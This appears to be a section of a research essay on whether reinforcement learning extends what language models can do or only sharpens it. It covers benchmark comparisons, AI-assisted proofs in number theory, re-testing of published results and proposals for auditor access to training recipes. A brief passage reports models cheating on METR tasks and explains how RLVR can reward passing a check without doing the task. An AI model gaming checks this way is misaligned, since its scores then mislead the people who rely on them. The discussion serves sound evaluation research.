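Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 score within 3 points of GPT-5.4 on the science test, and Kimi K2.6 is slightly ahead of it on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.4 has a clear lead on Terminal-Bench. Small differences in the table mean little because the developers used different harnesses and token limits.

Similar scores don't imply similar RL, because an open model may have learned from a closed one's outputs, as Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning did. Researchers studying such a model could find that its RL stage added little and wrongly conclude that the same was true of the model it learned from.

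MAI-Thinking-1 avoids most of this problem, but it has the lowest score in every column. Training without a teacher model may partly explain the low scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, though, because MAI-Thinking-1 is also Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model, and Microsoft AI says it didn't train the model on terminal tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

The open models also trail the newest closed ones. The table stops at GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra. By the time researchers have tested an open model at high k and published the results, frontier developers have usually released newer models.

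How much this delay matters depends on the prediction. A single well-documented open run can refute a claim about what RL can never do, however old the model is. A claim that RL usually only sharpens is about typical training, so it would need support from several large runs with different tasks and base models. For testing whether coverage shrinks as RL continues, the length of the run and access to its checkpoints matter more than the model's leaderboard rank. An open run with tens of millions of attempts and a checkpoint every few hundred updates would be a better test than a stronger model whose developer released only the final weights.

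## The view that a model's results can settle the question without its recipe

Developers publish their models' achievements much more readily than their checkpoints. In autumn 2026, those achievements included proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs are hard to explain under the sharpening view, which holds that RL only makes a model more reliable on problems its base version could already solve. One could therefore argue that the results already refute that view, whatever the recipe was.

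### Results on hard and open problems

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the test. Astra solved all but one of the Tier 4 problems in a version of the test that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%.

The people who set these problems know the answers, so Astra could have trained on something similar. Open problems are better evidence for the argument because nobody had a solution to put in the training data.

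OpenAI announced two results on prime numbers with the launch, one of which concerns the gaps between primes. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. Other mathematicians had lowered this bound to 246 by 2014, where it stayed for 12 years. *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) lowered it to 240 in late August 2026. A few days later, OpenAI published a proof of a bound of 186.

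Proofs of this kind shift a fixed pattern of whole numbers along the number line. If the pattern contains at least two primes infinitely often, those primes are never further apart than the pattern's width, so a proof that works for a narrower pattern gives a smaller bound. Only certain widths are possible, and the smallest possible improvement on 246 was 240.

The other result, in OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes*, raises Robert Rankin's classic lower bound for the longest gap between consecutive primes up to X by a factor of log log X. The abstract credits the proof to Astra.

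On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis had been open since 1859 and concerns where a function closely tied to the distribution of primes equals zero. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September.

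### How firmly the proofs stand

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

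The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, they checked that the statement in the code matches Riemann's and that the proof adds no unproven assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team had compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines by 29 November. The proof is almost certainly correct, though mathematicians don't yet understand how it works.

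The status of the bound on prime gaps is less settled, partly because so many people were improving it at once.

| Bound | Who announced it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 246 | Polymath, a collaboration of mathematicians | 2014 |
| 240 | Stadlmann | 31 August 2026 |
| 212 | Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for proofs | 3 September 2026 |
| 188 | Anthropic | Early September 2026 |
| 186 | OpenAI, with Astra | 3 September 2026 |
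| 182 | Romyar Sharifi, with Astra | 4 September 2026 |

The last row comes from *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that names Astra as its author and Sharifi as the person who prompted it. If it is right, it beat OpenAI's record after one day. In October, Lewulis wrote in *Clusters of primes revisited* (2026) that Stadlmann had "established" 240, but that several other preprints, including OpenAI's, "claim" improvements. He also mentioned a newer preprint in which other researchers use the methods of OpenAI's paper to improve the bounds for clusters of three to six primes.

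OpenAI had also published ten proofs by an internal version of Astra around the start of August, with Lean code for each. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, and that none of the proofs had been peer reviewed. Claims of novelty also need checking. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that other people had already published.

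The argument from results doesn't depend on every one of these proofs being correct. The Riemann proof alone shows that a system built around a frontier model can solve a problem that everyone else had failed to solve.

### Why a new theorem doesn't refute sharpening

The sharpening claim is about how a finished model compares with its base version, while a new theorem shows that the finished model did something people hadn't. The base model might still have found the same proof with enough attempts.

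Suppose a proof requires 20 choices, and the base model gets each one right half the time. A whole attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If RL raises the chance to 90% at each choice, an attempt succeeds 12% of the time, and the finished model finds the proof after about eight attempts on average.

With a limit of 256 attempts, RL has clearly extended what this model can solve, because pass@256 rises from 0.02% to almost 100%. But a defender of the sharpening view could say that RL only made the model more reliable at choices it already got right half the time. An outsider who sees only the finished proof cannot tell whether the base model's chance of producing it was one in a million, one in ten or zero.

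The harness could also produce this proof without any RL. If it checked each choice and let the base model try again after a mistake, the model would need about two tries per choice, or 40 in all. Real proofs are harder, because Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it helps finish the proof. Still, a system that can test its own work may solve problems that its model rarely solves in a single attempt.

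Given the new theorems, two claims cannot both be true: that a base model can reproduce only solutions people have already written down, and that nothing after pretraining takes it any further. Someone who thinks that RL only sharpens can drop the first claim and hold that pretraining lets a model combine known techniques in new ways.

### Where the ideas and the effort came from

Mathematicians have begun to examine whether the proofs contain new ideas. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that this proof uses many things "people had toyed with" but hadn't put together. His first impression was that Claude's proof of the full hypothesis uses completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how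 much is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques.

Astra's results on primes seem to extend existing methods. *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (2026) lists the main advance in the long-gaps proof as a theorem that replaces the final stage of the earlier approach. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who obtained the bound of 186, told 韩 (2026) in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186* that the result makes fuller use of a method developed by Maynard and Terence Tao, and that it isn't a major mathematical breakthrough.

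Recombined ideas aren't reliable evidence for sharpening, because RL could have taught Astra to combine techniques that its base version never combined. A new idea isn't reliable evidence against sharpening either, since it could have come from pretraining. In the launch announcement, OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, RL and alignment together, without saying how much each contributed.

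People also contributed. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered the search towards certain approaches, although he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Su chose the problem and kept going after early successes. He told 韩 that an internal version of Astra first got from 246 to 240, and soon to 188, but that the last step to 186 took the most work.

Computing power also explains some of the progress. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that Axiom's system used Stadlmann's ideas to reach 212, and that mathematicians consider this close to what she could have reached with more time and computing power. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) noted that Stadlmann made her improvement without AI, and that it was small only because her aim was to present the new technique. A smaller number is therefore a poor measure of how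 much a model contributed.

### Successes without a count of failures

OpenAI stated that each of its ten August proofs cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Ten proofs would be a success rate of 83% if it tried 12 problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000.

The missing number matters for the sharpening debate because a base model can also succeed occasionally given enough attempts. Solving ten of 12 problems would be much harder to attribute to many attempts than solving ten of 1,000.

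In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 and tested five AI systems on them. The systems had a budget of $300 per problem and worked without human help. A system got credit only if it proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean. Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

Solving even two open problems autonomously is impressive. Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems partly for their difficulty, and the budget was less than a sixth of the limit OpenAI gave for its ten proofs, so this success rate wouldn't be directly comparable with OpenAI's even if OpenAI published one. But someone who heard about the two solutions and not the 66 failures would get a very different impression of Astra from someone who knew about both.

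### One model, several scores

The harness can change a score by more than the difference between two models. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave and then solve them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested Astra with two harnesses on launch day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for like-for-like comparisons, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

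OpenAI printed the higher figure in its launch table. According to a footnote, OpenAI's harness changes two settings to better match real-world use, and the changes don't specifically target this test. Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2% in the same table. Astra leads Opus 5 by about 32 points on the standard harness, but switching to OpenAI's harness adds 37 points to Astra's score.

Both figures for Astra are legitimate. The higher one is closer to what a customer could get from the complete product, and the lower one is better for comparing models. Measuring RL's contribution would require two more scores, one for Astra's base version on each harness. Subtracting the harness's 37 points from the total wouldn't isolate it, because RL may have taught Astra to keep and use good notes, in which case the base version might gain almost nothing from the same harness.

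OpenAI also notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers, so the table doesn't show what Astra achieves at a fixed effort level. Taking the maximum can also inflate the score by chance. Suppose a model has five effort settings, and its true accuracy on a 43-problem test is 60% at every one. If the five scores varied independently, the best would average about 69%. In practice, the effect would be smaller, because the problems are the same at every setting and the scores would partly rise and fall together.

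Which model scores higher also depends on the test. Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by about 10 points on FrontierMath Tier 4 but trails it by about 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on one scoring decision. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to about 14 months of progress if horizons double every three months, the rate Redwood Research found with AI spending capped. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the two higher figures are well beyond that.

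Cheating is a particular problem for the argument from results, because RLVR rewards a model for passing an automatic check. If a model learns during RL to pass the check without doing the task, its score rises without any improvement in its reasoning.

### Re-testing published gains

Outsiders can examine measurement problems more closely in open models. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR brings real progress but that researchers often overstate it. They attribute this to uneven evaluation, contamination, and side effects such as overconfidence.

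They tested for contamination using Mingqi Wu and colleagues' method, which gives models incomplete problems. The table shows how often the models reached the correct answer after seeing only the first 80% of a problem.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small Llama 3 model | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.0% | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0% | 52.5% | 3.3% |
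| Qwen3-14B-Base | 58.2% | 47.5% | 0% |

AMC is an American mathematics competition that is easier than the AIME. The Qwen models do well on the two older tests and almost completely fail on the newest. As a control, Tu and colleagues repeated the exercise with factual questions from the SimpleQA test. Qwen2.5-32B completed 23% of those exactly and the Llama model 20%, so Qwen is not much better than Llama at completing questions in general.

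The pattern strongly suggests memorisation, but the accuracy figures probably exaggerate it. A model given 80% of an easy problem can sometimes guess the rest and solve it, which is much harder with an AIME problem. The result for Qwen2.5-32B matters because it was the largest base model in Yue and colleagues' mathematics comparisons, and some of its success at high k on older tests may have come from memory.

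Tu and colleagues also re-ran published RL models with the same prompts, answer checker and sampling limits, and averaged 32 attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, six of the seven models scored lower than their developers had reported.

| Model | Reported | Re-run | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% | −15.8 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% | −7.9 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6% | 66.5% | −6.1 |
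| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1% | 38.5% | −4.6 |
| ProRL's 1.5B model | 48.1% | 45.6% | −2.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6% | 77.3% | −1.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% | +1.6 |

Results on the other tests are more mixed. ProRL's model lost 8.7 points on Minerva but gained 6.4 on the AMC. Across all 14 comparisons, eight scores fell and six rose, with an average fall of about 2 points. Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points, so only the top few rows show a clear drop.

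They wrongly attribute the drop for STILL-3 partly to averaging over 64 attempts, which they say inflates a score compared with a single attempt. An average over many attempts has the same expected value as pass@1 and is less noisy, which is presumably why they averaged 32 attempts themselves. Differences in prompts, temperature or the answer checker are more likely causes.

These re-runs compare each trained model's new score with its reported one, not with its starting model's score, so they can't show directly how much of the gain from RL remains. Open-RS3 started from a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and DeepSeek reported a score of 28.9% for that small model on the same test. Using that figure, Open-RS3's gain would shrink from roughly 18 points to roughly 2 in the re-run. But a re-run of the starting model might change the 28.9% too.

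Yang also tested the starting models and still found a small gain in reliability in most cases, so careful re-testing can shrink a gain without removing it.

Tu and colleagues also found that some models score higher partly because they attempt more questions. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 left only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted, at 34.6% compared with 27.5% for V3, but it did only modestly on the questions that V3 had skipped. An overall score combines the effects of attempting more questions and answering more accurately.

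They recommend avoiding these problems by giving the base and trained models the same number of attempts, plotting accuracy at each value of k, and repeating every evaluation with at least three random seeds. They also want researchers to publish the sampling settings and include a test too new for the model to have seen. Their experiments took about 3,500 GPU-hours in total, or $7,000 at $2 an hour, so careful re-testing of small models is affordable.

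### What paid access can test

Outsiders can apply most of this advice to a frontier model that they can use only through the developer's paid service, but they can't compare it with the base version.

| Claim about a frontier model | Can a paying user test it? | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches a certain accuracy at a fixed budget | Yes | The same problems, spending limit and number of attempts for every model |
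| Its score doesn't depend on memorised problems | Largely | Problems written after the training data ends |
| Its score depends on the harness | Yes | A public harness to compare with the developer's |
| It solves more problems when it gets more attempts | Yes | Pass@k for the finished model |
| It beats the previous model at the same cost | Yes, but not why | Both models, while the older one is still on sale |
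| RL extended what its base version could solve | No | The base version, and the sources of the training data |
| Coverage shrank as RL continued | No | Checkpoints from during the run |

*FrontierMath Erdős* is a nearly ideal test of the first claim, since every system gets the same problems and the same budget, and Lean checks whether it has succeeded. For the second claim, outsiders can use the cutoff date OpenAI has stated for Astra's training data, 6 August 2026. They could also try the partial-problem test on Astra, but a finished model has learned to follow instructions rather than just continue a text, so its failure to complete a problem would be weaker evidence that it hadn't seen the problem.

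A model set to minimum reasoning effort writes less before answering, but it uses the same parameters as at high effort. RL has already changed those parameters, so the model can't substitute for the base version. Comparing low and high effort measures the benefit of longer reasoning in a trained model.

Comparing a model with an older one from the same developer doesn't settle the question either. Astra scored about 15 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierMath Tier 4, but that lead could come from pretraining, from RL or from what Astra learned from the older model's outputs.

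## The view that recipes should stay private, and what limited disclosure could test

A developer could run the tests that paying users can't, because it has the base model, the checkpoints and the training records. Publishing a full recipe would be one way to let outsiders check the results, but developers have reasons to refuse, and these are much stronger for some parts of a recipe than for others.

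### The reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some information private. Some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". The second reason covers most of a recipe.

The commercial worry is largely about rivals. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with talks between developers and outside evaluators as saying the companies feared that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to competitors.

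Developers have an obvious reason to protect their training tasks, which take skilled work to make. OpenAI uses vendors and experienced professionals to create data for its models, and a rival that obtained finished tasks could skip that expense. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* similarly argues that if developers had to share their internal models, each would invest less in abilities that rivals could also use. The essay counts this as a benefit because it would slow the race, but the prospect of rivals using its work is also why a company would resist sharing its tasks.

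Distillation is another concern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Hiding the recipe does little to prevent distillation, since a distiller needs the model's outputs, which any customer can buy. But the risk of distillation is a good reason not to publish all the attempts from a pass@256 test. They would include thousands of correct worked solutions, and Cai and colleagues needed only twenty teacher-solved problems per round.

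The risk of misuse applies mainly to tasks and base versions. A task list might include exercises in breaking into computers. A base version may lack the safety training that teaches the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, so selling access to it could be risky even if the developer kept the weights private.

### What each part of a recipe would give away

The table is an analysis of how these reasons apply to the four parts of a recipe.

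| Part | What a rival would gain | Risk of misuse | Less sensitive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute | An idea of the budget, but not of how to use it well | Very low | Number of attempts, to the nearest power of ten |
| Data and tasks | A list of skills to train, or the tasks themselves | High for some subjects | Which stages used other models' outputs |
| Base model | A measure of how good the pretraining was, or the model itself | High if outsiders can use it freely | Scores before RL |
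| Evaluation settings | Very little | Very low | Not needed |

Companies already reveal some details of their RL compute when it suits them, as OpenAI did with o3 and xAI did with Grok 4. Rivals would learn more from a compute total than from a multiplier, but they still wouldn't learn the algorithm or settings, which could be more useful to them. Even numerical precision made a large difference in some of Khatri and colleagues' runs.

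Developers may also keep recipes private simply because they gain little from being more open. Wan and colleagues found that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) in their transparency index all scored in the middle. They suggest that large developers want to avoid the lowest scores but gain little from leading. This is a conjecture based on five companies, and fear of rivals could produce the same pattern. Still, fewer companies are willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit transparency reports in 2025, down from 74% in 2024.

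### What European authorities can see

Developers must tell EU authorities more than they tell the public. They must notify the European Commission when developing a model with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Chambers' *Navigating the EU's AI Act* adds that they must keep detailed documentation of the architecture, training data and performance. Annex XI of the Act also lists training methods, key design choices and computational resources. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a standard form for this documentation, and developers who don't follow the Code must show compliance in other ways.

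In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains how to count training compute. The rules almost certainly cover RL, though the annex doesn't mention it by name. Developers must count any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, which includes the compute used by RL trainers. They must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. By the same logic, developers would have to count groups of attempts that an RL run discards because their rewards are identical.

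Developers needn't count the compute used for exploratory experiments, for training reward models (which grade attempts), or for training models whose outputs they use for distillation. Astra's total should therefore include the compute used to generate private training data with GPT-5.6, but not the compute used for GPT-5.6's own RL. Someone who wanted to know what RL had contributed over several generations of models would need both figures.

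The total is also a poor guide to the size of the RL stage. If a developer used 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for RL, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which would be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in this case, more than the whole RL stage.

The calculation behind the total could be more useful. One of the Commission's suggested methods converts GPU-hours to FLOP and treats periods with different numbers of chips separately. If a developer used this method and ran RL on a different number of chips from pretraining, the calculation would have a separate entry for RL, containing most of the figures that outsiders have to guess for Astra.

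The Commission can request information from developers, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it must protect any trade secrets it receives, so academic researchers can't use the documentation to test their findings.

### California and New York

State laws in the US require less information about training. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes California and New York as already requiring safety frameworks and system cards, but New York's law, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until January 2027. Both laws tie their requirements to annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Lawfare.

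California's law, SB 53, explicitly counts RL compute towards the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model, but developers don't have to publish the figure. System cards won't necessarily include it either, as OpenAI's card for Astra shows.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators may soon see more than regulators do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would get desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings it merely disliked.

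OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Under the proposal, according to The Indian Express, the evaluators would help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models, and check that companies follow the training practices they claim to follow. An evaluator with that access might well see the RL tasks, compute records and checkpoints. But its purpose would be to assess safety, so it would have no particular reason to measure pass@256 or publish details of the recipe.

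Anthropic put the plan into practice in mid-October by giving six METR employees access to its internal systems. Two versions of a Reuters report differ on what METR can see. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says model architecture is off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions only that Anthropic can redact certain architecture details from METR's publications. Without the architecture, METR might struggle to convert token counts into FLOP, but it could still run a pass@k test.

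Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, according to NDTV:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- METR is in the third, with employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

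Testing the sharpening claim would be a narrow investigation, but under the first tier Anthropic could block publication of an unwelcome result. The test would therefore need at least the publication rights of the second tier.

An outside reviewer has already published critical findings based on confidential material. In May, METR (2026) used non-public information to review the research and development section of an Anthropic risk report. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the results of an internal survey were weak evidence.

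These arrangements are still mostly voluntary. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in legislation.

### Proposals for wider access

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* goes much further and would make almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public immediately, as part of an agreement between the US and China. Researchers could then examine nearly every part of a recipe, but developers would lose any advantage they get from secrecy. *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the idea partly because evaluators such as METR currently have to justify each piece of information before they can publish it.

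Under other proposals, developers would share details only with selected parties. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, quotes a commitment by sixteen companies to be transparent about how they manage risk. The companies can withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society, but they should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, an AI-written summary, says METR has proposed sharing information about training with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, also wants governments and third-party evaluators to have deeper access, mainly to check claims about loss of control.

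### The smallest disclosure for each prediction

Researchers could use the same kind of access to test small-model findings. An auditor would run the models inside the company and publish only a summary of the results. The table is an analysis of the minimum each test would need, not an offer from any developer or evaluator.

| Prediction | What the auditor runs | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
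| The base model catches up at high k | 256 attempts per problem on the base and final checkpoints | Two pass@k curves, and whether training between them used other models' solutions |
| Coverage shrinks, or grows, as RL continues | The same test on about five checkpoints | Pass@1 and pass@256 for each, problems gained and lost, the percentage of the RL run completed, and the total number of attempts to the nearest power of ten |
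| A few teacher solutions extend coverage | The same test before and after each stage | Change in pass@256, and whether that stage used a teacher |
| Gains are finishing and reliability | Eight attempts per problem on both versions, with ample tokens | Yang's figures for finishing, reliability and reach |
| The advantage narrows with size | Base and finished versions at two or more sizes | The gain at each size, and each model's RL compute as a multiple of the smallest model's |

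These tests don't require developers to publish the weights, the task list or an exact compute figure. For the second prediction, the percentage completed puts the checkpoints in order, and the rough number of attempts shows whether the run went far beyond those in the small studies.

The first test also requires knowing whether the base model was trained on output from older models that had gone through RL. The auditor could check the data records and publish a yes or no, perhaps with that output's rough share of the training tokens.

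Suppose the auditor uses 821 problems, as Yue and colleagues did, and 82 of them are solved within 256 attempts by one version but not the other. If each version solves about half of those 82, the 95% margin on the difference in pass@256 is about 2 percentage points. The auditor could then detect a loss like the 5 points Yue and colleagues measured, but not a difference of 1 point.

### Cost, choice of problems and trust

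The computation would be affordable. Testing the base and final versions would cost about $126,000, and testing five checkpoints about $315,000, assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $30 per million tokens. Attempts of 100,000 tokens would cost ten times as much. The developer would also have to keep old checkpoints and assign engineers to run them, which might be a bigger obstacle than the computing cost during a busy training schedule.

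Choosing the problems is harder. Coverage might grow in programming and shrink in mathematics, so whoever picks the subjects could influence the result. The auditor should choose the subjects before seeing any scores, and write new problems of suitable difficulty. The models would run on the developer's computers, so the auditor should assume the problems are no longer secret after the test.

Outsiders would have to trust that the auditor saw the right checkpoints and complete records. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows that auditors may not get complete records at first. According to Reuters, the investigators planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting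 evaluators had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

The auditor's business ties matter too. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

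Staffing is another worry. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. This is a fair objection to a general safety audit, but a weaker one to a fixed test on two checkpoints.

Developers have to trust the auditor not to leak what it sees. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes outside security advice, regular reviews of staff access, and security tests and audits at least once a year. Reuters' sources mentioned a possible ban on evaluators working inside two companies at once. Different teams might then have to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and their results would be comparable only if they used the same problems, token limits and number of attempts.

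Even the curves could help rivals. If Astra's base version nearly matched the finished model at pass@256, rivals would learn that earlier training accounted for much of what the model could solve, and might move money from RL to pretraining. The developer could limit this advantage by publishing only the difference at k = 256, or by waiting until it had replaced the model. A delayed disclosure can still be useful to outsiders, as R1-Zero's missing settings were when DeepSeek published them about eight months after release.
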